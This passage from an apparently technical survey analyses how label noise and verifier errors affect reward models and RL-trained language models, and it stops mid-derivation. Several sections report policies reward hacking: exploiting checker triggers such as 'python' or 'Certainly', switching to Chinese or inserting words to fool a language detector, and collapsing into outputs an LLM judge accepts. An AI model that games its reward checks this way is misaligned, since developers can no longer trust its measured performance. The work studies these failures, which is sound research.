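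Wu also tested the rankings with best-of-N selection. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored the selected responses. Selection by the clean model raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the swap rate rose and disappeared at 50%. The test favours the clean model, which scored its own selections, and can't detect any bias that model learned from HH-RLHF.

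Adding responses can never lower the highest score among them, so this score has to rise as the number of responses grows, whichever reward model is used. That includes the reward model trained on 50% swapped labels, whose rising scores Wu finds worrying.

### Random errors and answer length

The swaps also changed how strongly the scores correlated with response length. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.16 in the clean reward model, 0.22 at swap rates of 10% and 20%, and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it was 0.15, about the same as without any swaps. Wu highlights a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but this compares a Pearson correlation with a Spearman correlation, which uses only the points' ranks.

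The rise to 0.29 is still notable because the swaps did not favour long responses. It probably occurred because almost every pair provides some evidence about length, while few provide evidence about rarer distinctions, such as whether a medical claim is true. At a swap rate of 30%, a close comparison takes about six times as many labels to settle, so a reward model may still have enough data to learn that length matters but not enough to learn the rarer distinctions. Random label errors could then make a reward model rely more on superficial features, even if the labeller has no extra preference for them.

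This explanation can't apply at 50%, where the labels contain no information about length. Any remaining relationship must come from the pretrained model, the training procedure or chance.

### Swaps on selected pairs

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively, on either the pairs with the largest reward gaps ("easy" pairs) or those with the smallest ("hard" pairs). Reversing the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the easy ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after Wu reversed the hard pairs, compared with 23% for the easy ones. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more harm than the same number of errors on clear ones.

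An earlier experiment on the same dataset suggests the opposite. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, showing each the data in a different order. For every training pair, they subtracted the score of the response labelled as rejected from the score of the one labelled as preferred, and called the average difference across the ten models the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so on average the models favoured the rejected response even though they had trained on the opposite label.

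The researchers sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone. On a separate validation set, the models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing. Those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing, and the rest did much better. Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups and retraining improved validation accuracy.

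The pairs with the lowest strength had labels that contradicted what the reward models had learned from the rest of the data, so low strength doesn't mean that the labeller had only a slight preference. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16.4% of the 500 lowest-strength validation pairs, compared with 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero and 95.6% of those with the highest strength.

Judging by these results, reversing the lowest 30% of pairs should do little harm and might even help, since many of those labels were wrong or uninformative. Reversing the highest 30% should be very damaging. Wu found the opposite. *Aligning to Illusions* doesn't explain which model was used to calculate the gaps, or whether a large negative gap counted as small or large. If only gaps close to zero counted as small, the results still conflict, because Wang and colleagues' reward models learned almost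 nothing from such pairs. Wu's experiment shows that equal numbers of errors can do very different amounts of damage, but it is weak evidence about which pairs matter most.

The improvement from flipping low-strength labels also has two possible explanations. The labels may have been wrong, or they may have been correct exceptions to a mistake most labellers made. Suppose most labellers choose the longer answer and a few choose a shorter, more accurate one. Ten reward models trained on these labels would probably give the few accurate choices a negative strength. Flipping them would make correct labels wrong but raise accuracy on a validation set with the same bias.

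GPT-4's judgments make the first explanation more plausible, though GPT-4 may have shared some of the labellers' biases. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the whole dataset, those trained with corrected labels did worse than the others on the original validation labels but better overall on GPT-4's labels, so which method looks better depends on the labels used for evaluation.

### Noise in graded preferences

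Some datasets also record how much better one response is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, where labels range from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Along with the rewards, their method learns cut-off points that divide the possible gaps between two responses' rewards into seven ranges, one for each label. Developers therefore don't have to decide in advance how large a gap counts as "slightly better".

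The researchers corrupted the labels in two ways. In what they call systematic shift noise, they moved a label one step up or down with equal probability, without going past the ends of the scale. In random noise, they replaced the label with one drawn at random from the seven possible labels. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks that measure how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

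| Labels altered | Shift, RewardBench | Shift, RM-Bench | Random, RewardBench | Random, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.669 | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.655 | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.647 | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The shift never reverses a preference. A label of +1 can become 0 or +2 but not −1, so at worst the shift turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. Its direction is also random, so the errors had hardly any consistent bias. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that the learned cut-offs absorb systematic biases, but a simpler explanation for the stable results is that the labels still showed which response was better.

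The cut-offs are also the same for every pair, so they could adapt to a labeller that exaggerates all its preferences, but not to one that overrates long answers in particular. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about biased preferences.

The random noise is milder than swapping the same share of labels, because a new label has only a three in seven chance of favouring the other response and can also repeat the old label. On average, redrawing a share c of the labels weakens the evidence about which response is better as much as swapping c/2 of them would. The row for 50% is therefore comparable to Wu's swaps at 25%, and the row for 100% to swaps at 50%.

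At 25% random noise, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench average fell by almost four points, though Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at this noise level as matching the baseline. The effect also varied by task. With half the labels redrawn, RewardBench's safety score fell only from 0.897 to 0.878, while its score for difficult chat questions fell from 0.728 to 0.636. Its reasoning score was lower at 50% noise (0.619) than at 75% (0.724), so some of the differences probably come from variation between training runs.

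Reward gaps are also hard to compare between models whose rewards differ in scale. On the pairs that each model ranked wrongly, the average gap was 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.50 for Afsharrad and colleagues' method. They interpret this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But their method penalises large cut-offs, which discourages large gaps of every kind, and the ordinary loss has no such penalty. The smaller errors may partly result from a smaller scale. Dividing each error by the model's typical gap would make the comparison fairer.

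Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that three kinds of noise harmed trained policies to a similar degree at equal error rates. However, none of the three consistently favoured a particular kind of output.

### Students that outperform their labellers

A real AI labeller's mistakes are less uniform than random swaps, so another approach is to use a weak model as the labeller and see whether a stronger one learns its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its best possible performance, the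 ceiling. They report results as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. As the research group EleutherAI notes, a student that perfectly copied its labeller, mistakes included, would get 0.

On language-processing tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. An extra loss term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labeller, raised the share to nearly 80%. Results were particularly poor for reward modelling, which the researchers tested on OpenAI's preference data for ChatGPT. The best method there was to first train the student on the task's text without labels, but the student still fell far short of the ceiling.

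The researchers hoped that a strong model would already have enough knowledge of the task that training on weak labels would merely draw it out. But they acknowledge that their experiments may have made it unusually easy for the strong model to avoid imitating the errors in those labels. A strong model may not have learned features that predict a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour, including human mistakes, very well.

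The relative size of the labeller and the reward model also matters, because a smaller reward model is less likely to be right where its labeller is wrong. The labeller is often the larger of the two, as when a 72-billion-parameter judge labelled mathematical solutions for a reward model a tenth of its size.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports a similar test on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with two model families. In each case, a model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from half of the training data and labelled the other half for a student with 8 billion parameters.

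The student outperformed its labeller in nine of the twelve tests on the dataset it had trained on. The differences ranged from −3.1 to +4.9 percentage points and averaged +1.2. Some PGRs were very high only because there was hardly any gap to recover. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the Qwen student scored 0.8 points above its labeller and had a PGR of about 1,000%, because the ceiling was less than 0.1 points above the labeller.

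Le and colleagues emphasise that these gains transfer poorly to other datasets, but their results are more favourable to the weak labels than this suggests. On datasets that neither model had trained on, the student outperformed its labeller in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 2.4 points on average. The student scored 6.4 points below the ceiling there, but the researchers attribute only 1.15 points of this to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall remained even when the student learned from the original labels.

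The confidence term from Burns and colleagues' experiments was less useful here, improving on plain training in only six of the twelve same-dataset tests. Le and colleagues did better by penalizing changes to the student's internal representations, and with this penalty the student equalled or outperformed its labeller in all twelve. This fits the idea that a student uses what it learned in pretraining to correct mistakes, and that too much training on weak labels can erase this advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a similar theoretical result, that excessive training makes the student overfit the labeller's mistakes.

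These tests can't detect a bias in the original datasets. The labeller learned from the original labels, and the researchers used labels from the same sources to measure accuracy. If those labels favour long answers, a student that does the same counts as correct.

### Errors that a better student still inherits

A student model can outperform its labeller without correcting the labeller's systematic errors. Suppose a labeller makes random errors on 90% of the pairs, where it is right 85% of the time, and is always wrong on the other 10%, which are the hard cases. Its overall accuracy is 76.5%. A student that averages out the random errors but copies the systematic ones reaches 90%. If the ceiling is 100%, the student's performance gap recovered (PGR) is 57%, even though it is wrong on every hard case.

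Theory can help predict which errors a student will copy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses students that fit a linear function and shows that some of them filter out the part of a labeller's error that their features can't express. Two labellers with equal accuracy can therefore produce students of different quality. A student would probably still copy a bias towards length, because a language model can easily represent length. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on biased labels doesn't converge to the correct function. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises other theoretical work that also implies that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible.

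The finding that reward models tolerate 30 to 40% wrong labels therefore applies only to random flips, and only to accuracy averaged over all pairs without a correction for guessing. The finding that they are stable under shifted grades is narrower still, because no preference changed direction. Neither result gives a safe error rate for an AI labeller whose mistakes follow a pattern. If a labeller always prefers the wrong answer on a topic that makes up 1% of the data, the reward model can learn to do the same while its overall accuracy falls by at most about one percentage point. If the same labeller also labels the test set, the measured accuracy won't fall at all. Detecting the error requires reference labels from another source and a separate score for that topic.

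## Experiments that put errors into the reward during reinforcement learning

A full comparison requires corrupting a reward model's labels and then training a policy with each version of the reward. Most researchers who have trained policies this way leave out the reward model. They take a task that a program can check exactly, make the program err in a chosen way, and train a policy directly on its results. They use the correct checker to measure the policy's true performance at every step of training.

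Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy writes several answers to each question, the checker gives each answer a reward r of 0 or 1, and the algorithm computes each answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for that question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

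### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each of 500 steps, a model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The two main models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, had no instruction tuning. The table shows their accuracy on new sums after training with different checkers.

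| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
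| Rejects right answers that don't use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers less than 100% off | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors and systematic false negatives make the policy learn more slowly but end up about as good. This fits Qwen better than OLMo, which finished 13.5 points lower when the checker randomly rejected half of its right answers. The learning rate fell during each run, so the scores can't show whether OLMo would have caught up with more training.

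The systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected a layout, the policy stopped using it and then learned arithmetic normally. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant almost every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models still improved at arithmetic, but a developer would hardly want either habit, and measuring accuracy doesn't reveal them. The policy can avoid these errors only if the checker accepts some other kind of answer, so it would learn nothing in a domain where the checker rejected every answer.

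Systematic false positives had much worse effects. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the policy soon learned to give them. By about step 50 nearly every answer earned a 1, the advantages fell to zero, and accuracy levelled off far below the level reached with the correct checker, which the researchers call a plateau. In the "python" case, accuracy fell almost to zero, which they call a collapse. The pattern was the same with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms (apart from a slight late decline in one run), and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

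### "Certainly" and "python"

The checker treated the two words the same way, but the models had learned to use them in different kinds of answers. Models trained with the "Certainly" checker began their answers with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Models trained with the "python" checker wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, so rewarding the word also rewarded a bad way of answering. In the researchers' example, the invented output was −33.054 for the sum above, and the correct answer is 79.637.

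Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the "conditional advantage". They compute every answer's advantage using the correct checker, then average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose two of four answers are right, and right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. A trigger that appears in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0, and a trigger that appears only in the two wrong answers has −1.

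To test the measure, the researchers collected 10,240 answers from OLMo before training and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 models, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. The paper gives four examples:

| Phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
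| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct answers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while rare ones died out. With the phrase "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

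The difference between the last two phrases probably comes from which behavior the policy learned first. A right answer and an answer with the trigger earn the same reward, so once the policy reliably produces one, it has little reward to gain from learning the other. The evidence for this pattern is one run per phrase on one model, and 18 of the runs hit a time limit before the end. A developer could use the measure and a sample of correct labels to test a suspected trigger, but not to find triggers that nobody suspects.

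### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

The checker that accepted "python" made few errors at first, because the untrained models seldom wrote the word. Its false-positive rate rose because the policy changed. In another test, Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted to only the half above or below the right answer. The new checker made strictly fewer errors, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy towards systematic over- or underestimates.

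When the checker accepted answers with the trigger "python" only 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and learned almost normally. A wrong answer with the trigger then earned 0.5 on average and a right answer earned 1, so learning arithmetic brought more reward.

The same error can affect policies differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But when the checker accepted "Certainly", it reached a much lower plateau than the base models. It also collapsed under most of the checkers that accepted approximate answers, probably because it could already produce nearly correct ones. Errors can also interact. When the checker both accepted "Certainly" and rejected English answers, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and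 was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed.

For plateaus, using the correct checker in one step out of ten brought accuracy close to that of the delayed pattern. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the correct checks restored accuracy without removing the unwanted habit, because the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning.

These errors were artificial, but real checkers also produce false positives, which do serious harm only if the policy can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the problem. In one surveyed experiment, by Zhao and colleagues, an LLM judge tended to approve answers that opened with the language of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs with an LLM judge collapsed, mostly into empty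 outputs that the judge accepted. In a programming task, however, flawed unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20.

### False positives and false negatives at random

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, found that false positives harmed learning more than false negatives. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach a given point and randomly reversed some of its rewards. The arm learned even when the reward missed a very large share of successes, but performance dropped sharply as the false-positive rate rose. They argue that a false positive encourages the robot to return to the wrong place, whereas a robot that misses some rewards can still learn from the others.

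That explanation suits systematic errors better than the random ones they tested, since a random false positive doesn't favour any particular wrong place in the long run. Egashira and colleagues also found that random false positives did fairly little harm. A formula from El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, helps to reconcile the results. If a checker randomly accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the average GRPO update keeps its direction but shrinks by the factor

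(1 − a − b) · σ / σ̃

Here σ is the standard deviation of the correct rewards and σ̃ is that of the noisy rewards. If the policy is right with probability p, then σ = √(p(1 − p)) and σ̃ = √(m(1 − m)), where m = a + (1 − a − b)p is the average noisy reward.

If a policy succeeds once in 100 attempts, a false-positive rate of 20% shrinks the update to 20% of its error-free size, because undeserved rewards far outnumber deserved ones. A false-negative rate of 20% shrinks it only to 89%. False negatives do more harm when the policy is usually right. If it succeeds in 90% of attempts, rejecting half of the right answers leaves 30% of the update, while accepting half of the wrong ones leaves 69%.

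Random false positives should therefore do the most damage when success is rare, as it is for a robot arm that has just begun to learn. The programming experiments in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also fit this prediction. Gupta and Joshi report that even training without errors scored only 20.8 in those experiments. At equal values of 1 − a − b, the policy scored 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives. False negatives should matter more late in training, which may be why OLMo finished lower with random rejections (80.0%) than with random acceptances (87.4%). Qwen showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

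Another reason systematic errors are asymmetric is that a policy gains reward by moving away from outputs the checker wrongly rejects and towards those it wrongly accepts. Formulas with constant error rates don't capture this, because the policy changes the rates as it moves.

### How much random noise policies tolerate

Qwen models have learned mathematics despite heavy random noise in the reward, but these results are weak evidence about other models or tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics dataset, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on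 graph problems, as Llama did.

The kind of noise also matters. A wrong reference answer that the policy never gives has no effect, because every attempt at the question earns zero, but training reinforces a wrong answer that the policy often gives. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes tests of the second kind, using wrong answers that a model had produced. Gupta and Joshi report a loss of 9 points on the same mathematics test when all the reference answers were of this kind. They add that 16.4% of the answers first taken to be wrong were correct, so some experiments may have had less noise than intended.

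Theorists also disagree about whether random noise only delays learning. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that it lowers the final accuracy when training includes a fixed KL penalty, because the noise shrinks the reward but not the penalty. The claim that noise only delays learning is safest when this penalty is small or absent and training continues long enough.

### Corrections for a noisy checker

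If the error rates are known, a developer can adjust the policy's updates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the checker's reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (b = 0.2), the reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a checker that makes no errors.

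The forward correction needs only b. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected answers a weight of b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training directly lowers only the probability of wrong answers. Right answers then become more likely because probabilities sum to one. The weights stay moderate even when the error rates are high, whereas the backward correction divides by a number that may be close to zero.

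The backward and forward corrections both assume that error rates are the same for every question and answer. Cai and colleagues broke this assumption by setting the false-negative rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Without correction, average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell to 17.6%, below the 20.3% the model had before training. Accuracy was 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. But the false-positive rate was 20% for all formats, so the experiment did not test what happens when the policy can get more undeserved rewards by switching formats.

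In a more realistic test, they estimated b during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Using this estimate in the forward correction gave all four models higher average accuracy than training with the rule-based checker alone. The smallest Qwen model, for example, reached 33.7% instead of 31.6%. Accepting every answer that the language model approved lowered accuracy in three of the four models, perhaps because it introduced false positives. Using an LLM judge for all the rewards was worse than using the rules in every model, and it left a Llama model at 8.7%, below its 12.6% before training.

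El Mansouri and colleagues converted the scores of real pretrained reward models into yes or no, then corrected for the models' errors. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training questions and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of the altered answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The correction raised the accuracy of a small Llama policy trained on its rewards from 52.5% to 59.2%, and that of a small Qwen policy from 70.9% to 73.2%.

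These gains probably did not come from removing errors. In the version that does not divide by the standard deviation, subtracting the group's mean cancels a and leaves the ordinary update divided by 1 − a − b. For AceMath, this makes every update 1.7 times as large, whether the verdict was right or wrong. The method therefore works like a higher learning rate with a weaker penalty for change. In a test with artificial noise, the Llama policy reached 71.0% with the correction, compared with 65.7% with clean rewards. This is easier to explain by larger updates than by better labels.

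The estimated rates also did not show which reward model was better. The other model accepted 21.6% of altered answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones, so its value of 1 − a − b was 0.46, lower than AceMath's 0.59. Yet before correction, both policies did better with the other model than with AceMath. One possible reason is that a correct solution with a changed number is easier to reject than a policy's own mistake, so the true false-positive rates may have been higher than estimated.

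*Noisy Data is Destructive* reports that the forward correction and four other algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO when half of the reference answers were wrong. Constant error rates describe that noise poorly, because the checker makes the same mistake every time the policy gives the wrong reference answer. For the same reason, neither correction would remove the advantage of writing "python".

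### Policies rewarded by their own consensus

A policy can also supply its own labels. It writes several answers to a question, and every answer that agrees with the majority earns a 1, while the rest earn 0. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the errors that result. If the majority is right, all the rewards are correct. If 10 of 16 answers share a mistake and four are right, those 14 all get the wrong reward, and only the two that are wrong in some other way get the correct one. Training then makes the shared mistake more common, so the next majority is larger and produces more false positives. Unlike a random error, this one becomes harder to correct as the policy grows more confident.

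The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems in this way and compared the result with training on correct answers. The first column of results shows the average accuracy on six tests, and the second shows the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
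| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of answers that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Model's own judgment of each answer | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Two models voting together | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Majority voting improved average accuracy but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. It made the model more consistent, including on problems where its usual answer was wrong and a less common one was right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that prolonged training on majority votes made the reward jump and then performance drop.

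In a separate experiment on arithmetic, Tan and colleagues controlled the error rate and the mix of false positives and false negatives. At the same error rate, policies did worse when more of the errors were false positives. The errors that arose naturally from consensus also shifted toward false positives.

Their remedy, shown in the last row of the table, trains two models on different questions and pools their answers. It also gives partial credit when the models disagree and adjusts how many answers of each kind to train on, so the gain doesn't come from pooling alone. The abstract reports a 6.2% improvement over the best earlier method. This is a relative gain, equal to 2.2 percentage points.

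### Overoptimisation of a learned reward

In the classic experiment on optimising policies against imperfect reward models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They labelled preference pairs with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. As a policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, its gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off and fell, which is called overoptimisation. The experiment added no deliberate errors to the labels, and they were correct by the gold model's standard, so the overoptimisation came from the smaller reward models and their limited data.

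*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* extends this work by asking how far a policy can safely move for a given number of labels. The paper's experiments use a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond about log M, more divergence brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which allows 25% more divergence but only about 12% more improvement. Correcting every label in a dataset would therefore not make it safe to optimise without limit. The formula also assumes that the labels come from the reward that matters, so it gives no safe limit for a labeller with a systematic bias.

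### From a checker's verdicts to a reward model's scores

The finding most likely to carry over to a reward model trained on a checker's labels is that policies learn to exploit systematic false positives. If the labelled outputs include enough wrong answers that contain "python" and were marked correct, a reward model that fits the labels will score such answers as highly as right ones, and training will again reward the policy for producing them. An error may not carry over if the labelled outputs don't include the kind that triggers it. For example, a reward model can't learn to accept empty answers from a judge's labels if none of the labelled outputs is empty, though it may still score empty answers wrongly for other reasons.

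Plateaus seen with a checker may not occur with a reward model, so they need separate tests. A checker gives at most a 1, so a policy that always uses the trigger already earns the maximum. Most reward models have no maximum score, and they might score a correct answer containing the trigger higher than a wrong answer containing it. The policy could then learn both arithmetic and the bad habit, as it did when Egashira and colleagues alternated between the two checkers.

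The finding that training tolerates random noise applies less well to reward models. A checker that errs at random makes new errors each time it sees the same kind of answer, and these average out over training. A reward model learns from one fixed set of label errors. If it memorises some of them, or relies more on length because of them, as Wu's did after random swaps, the random errors in the labels become systematic errors in the reward. Experiments that add new noise at every step can't reproduce this effect.

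The self-confirming loop should weaken if developers collect all the labels before training the policy, because the policy's growing confidence can't change them. The loop can return if developers then collect new labels from the updated policy or from a model that shares its mistakes.

A direct test could reuse the arithmetic task. Researchers would label a fixed set of answers with the "python" checker, train a reward model on them, and compare a policy trained with that reward model to one trained on the checker itself. They could then replace some labels with correct ones. Correcting a random tenth of the labels would lower the share of wrong "python" answers labelled good only from 100% to 90%, and the experiments with unreliable triggers suggest that this share may have to fall closer to 50% before the policy stops exploiting the trigger. If 5% of the answers contained the trigger,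 reaching 50% would require experts to relabel half of the dataset if they chose answers at random, but at most 2.5% of it if they reviewed only answers with "python".

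## Statistical corrections from several labellers or a few expert labels

Relabelling an example corrects only that example. Statistical corrections estimate how a labeller errs in general, usually from a small set of expert labels, and then adjust all of its labels or the loss that the reward model minimises. With several AI labellers, a developer can sometimes estimate their error rates without expert labels.

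### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose three labellers mark each output as good (+1) or bad (−1), and nobody knows the correct labels. The product of two labellers' marks on an output is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the average product is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. For a labeller with accuracy c, the average product with the correct label would be 2c − 1. If two labellers' errors are independent given the correct label, and each labeller errs equally often on good and bad outputs, their average product with each other is

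m₁₂ = (2c₁ − 1)(2c₂ − 1)

With accuracies of 80%, 80% and 70%, the factors are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average products are then m₁₂ = 0.36, m₁₃ = 0.24 and m₂₃ = 0.24. A developer who sees only these three numbers can recover the first labeller's accuracy:

(2c₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ · m₁₃ / m₂₃ = 0.36 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.36

The square root is 0.6, which gives an accuracy of 80%. A root of −0.6 fits equally well, so the developer must also assume that the labellers are right more than half the time.

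The labellers' accuracies determine how much weight to give each vote. If good and bad outputs are equally common and the first two labellers outvote the third, the first two are right 87% of the time.

Now suppose the first two labellers share a bias towards long answers. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they make many of the same mistakes, which raises m₁₂ to 0.64. The formula now estimates their accuracy at 90% each and lowers its estimate for the third labeller from 70% to 65%. When the first two outvote the third, the method estimates a 98% chance that they are right, but the true figure is 73%. This error can't be detected from the three labellers' votes, because independent labellers with accuracies of 90%, 90% and 65% would agree equally often. Adding a fourth labeller would reveal the shared bias if the fourth's errors were independent of the others', because the agreement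 rates would then be inconsistent with four independent labellers, but not if the fourth had the same bias.

Snorkel, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2017, made this approach popular in programmatic weak supervision. It estimates the accuracies of labelling functions, which are programs its users write to label data, and combines their votes into one label.

Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues tried this on preference pairs in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024). In three large datasets, they kept the original labels for 1 to 10% of the data and used Snorkel to label the rest. Some of their labelling functions favoured responses that were longer, were harder to read, had a more positive tone, contained more numbers or used a less varied vocabulary. Others checked for phrases that GPT-4 had suggested or, in HH-RLHF, for offensive words.

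The combined labels improved reward models that had few original labels, but the benefit shrank as the number of original labels grew, which is unsurprising given how weak the functions were. On HH-RLHF, the length function matched the human choice in 52.4% of the pairs it labelled. By the formula for random flips, about 450 labels of that quality equal one correct label on a close pair. The most accurate function, a list of offensive words, reached 60% but labelled only 1.3% of pairs. The functions did better on the small MT-Bench dataset, where length alone reached 70%.

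The functions were also far from independent. Longer texts tend to repeat more words and contain more numbers, so at least three of the functions partly measured length, like the two biased labellers above. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because a single LLM judge is much more accurate than such rules. A developer could apply the same method to a panel of judges if their mistakes are independent.

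### Corrected losses for known error rates

Expert labels allow a more direct estimate of the AI labeller's error rates. If experts find 200 good outputs in a random sample and the labeller marked 40 of them as bad, its false-negative rate b is about 0.2. Its false-positive rate a is about the share of the sample's bad outputs that it marked as good.

With both rates, a developer can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Let ℓ₁ be the reward model's loss on an output if the label is "good" and ℓ₀ its loss if the label is "bad". The aim is to find replacement losses L₁ and L₀ whose average over the labeller's errors equals the loss under the correct label. A truly good output gets the label "good" with probability 1 − b, and a truly bad one gets it with probability a, so

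(1 − b)L₁ + bL₀ = ℓ₁

aL₁ + (1 − a)L₀ = ℓ₀

The solution is

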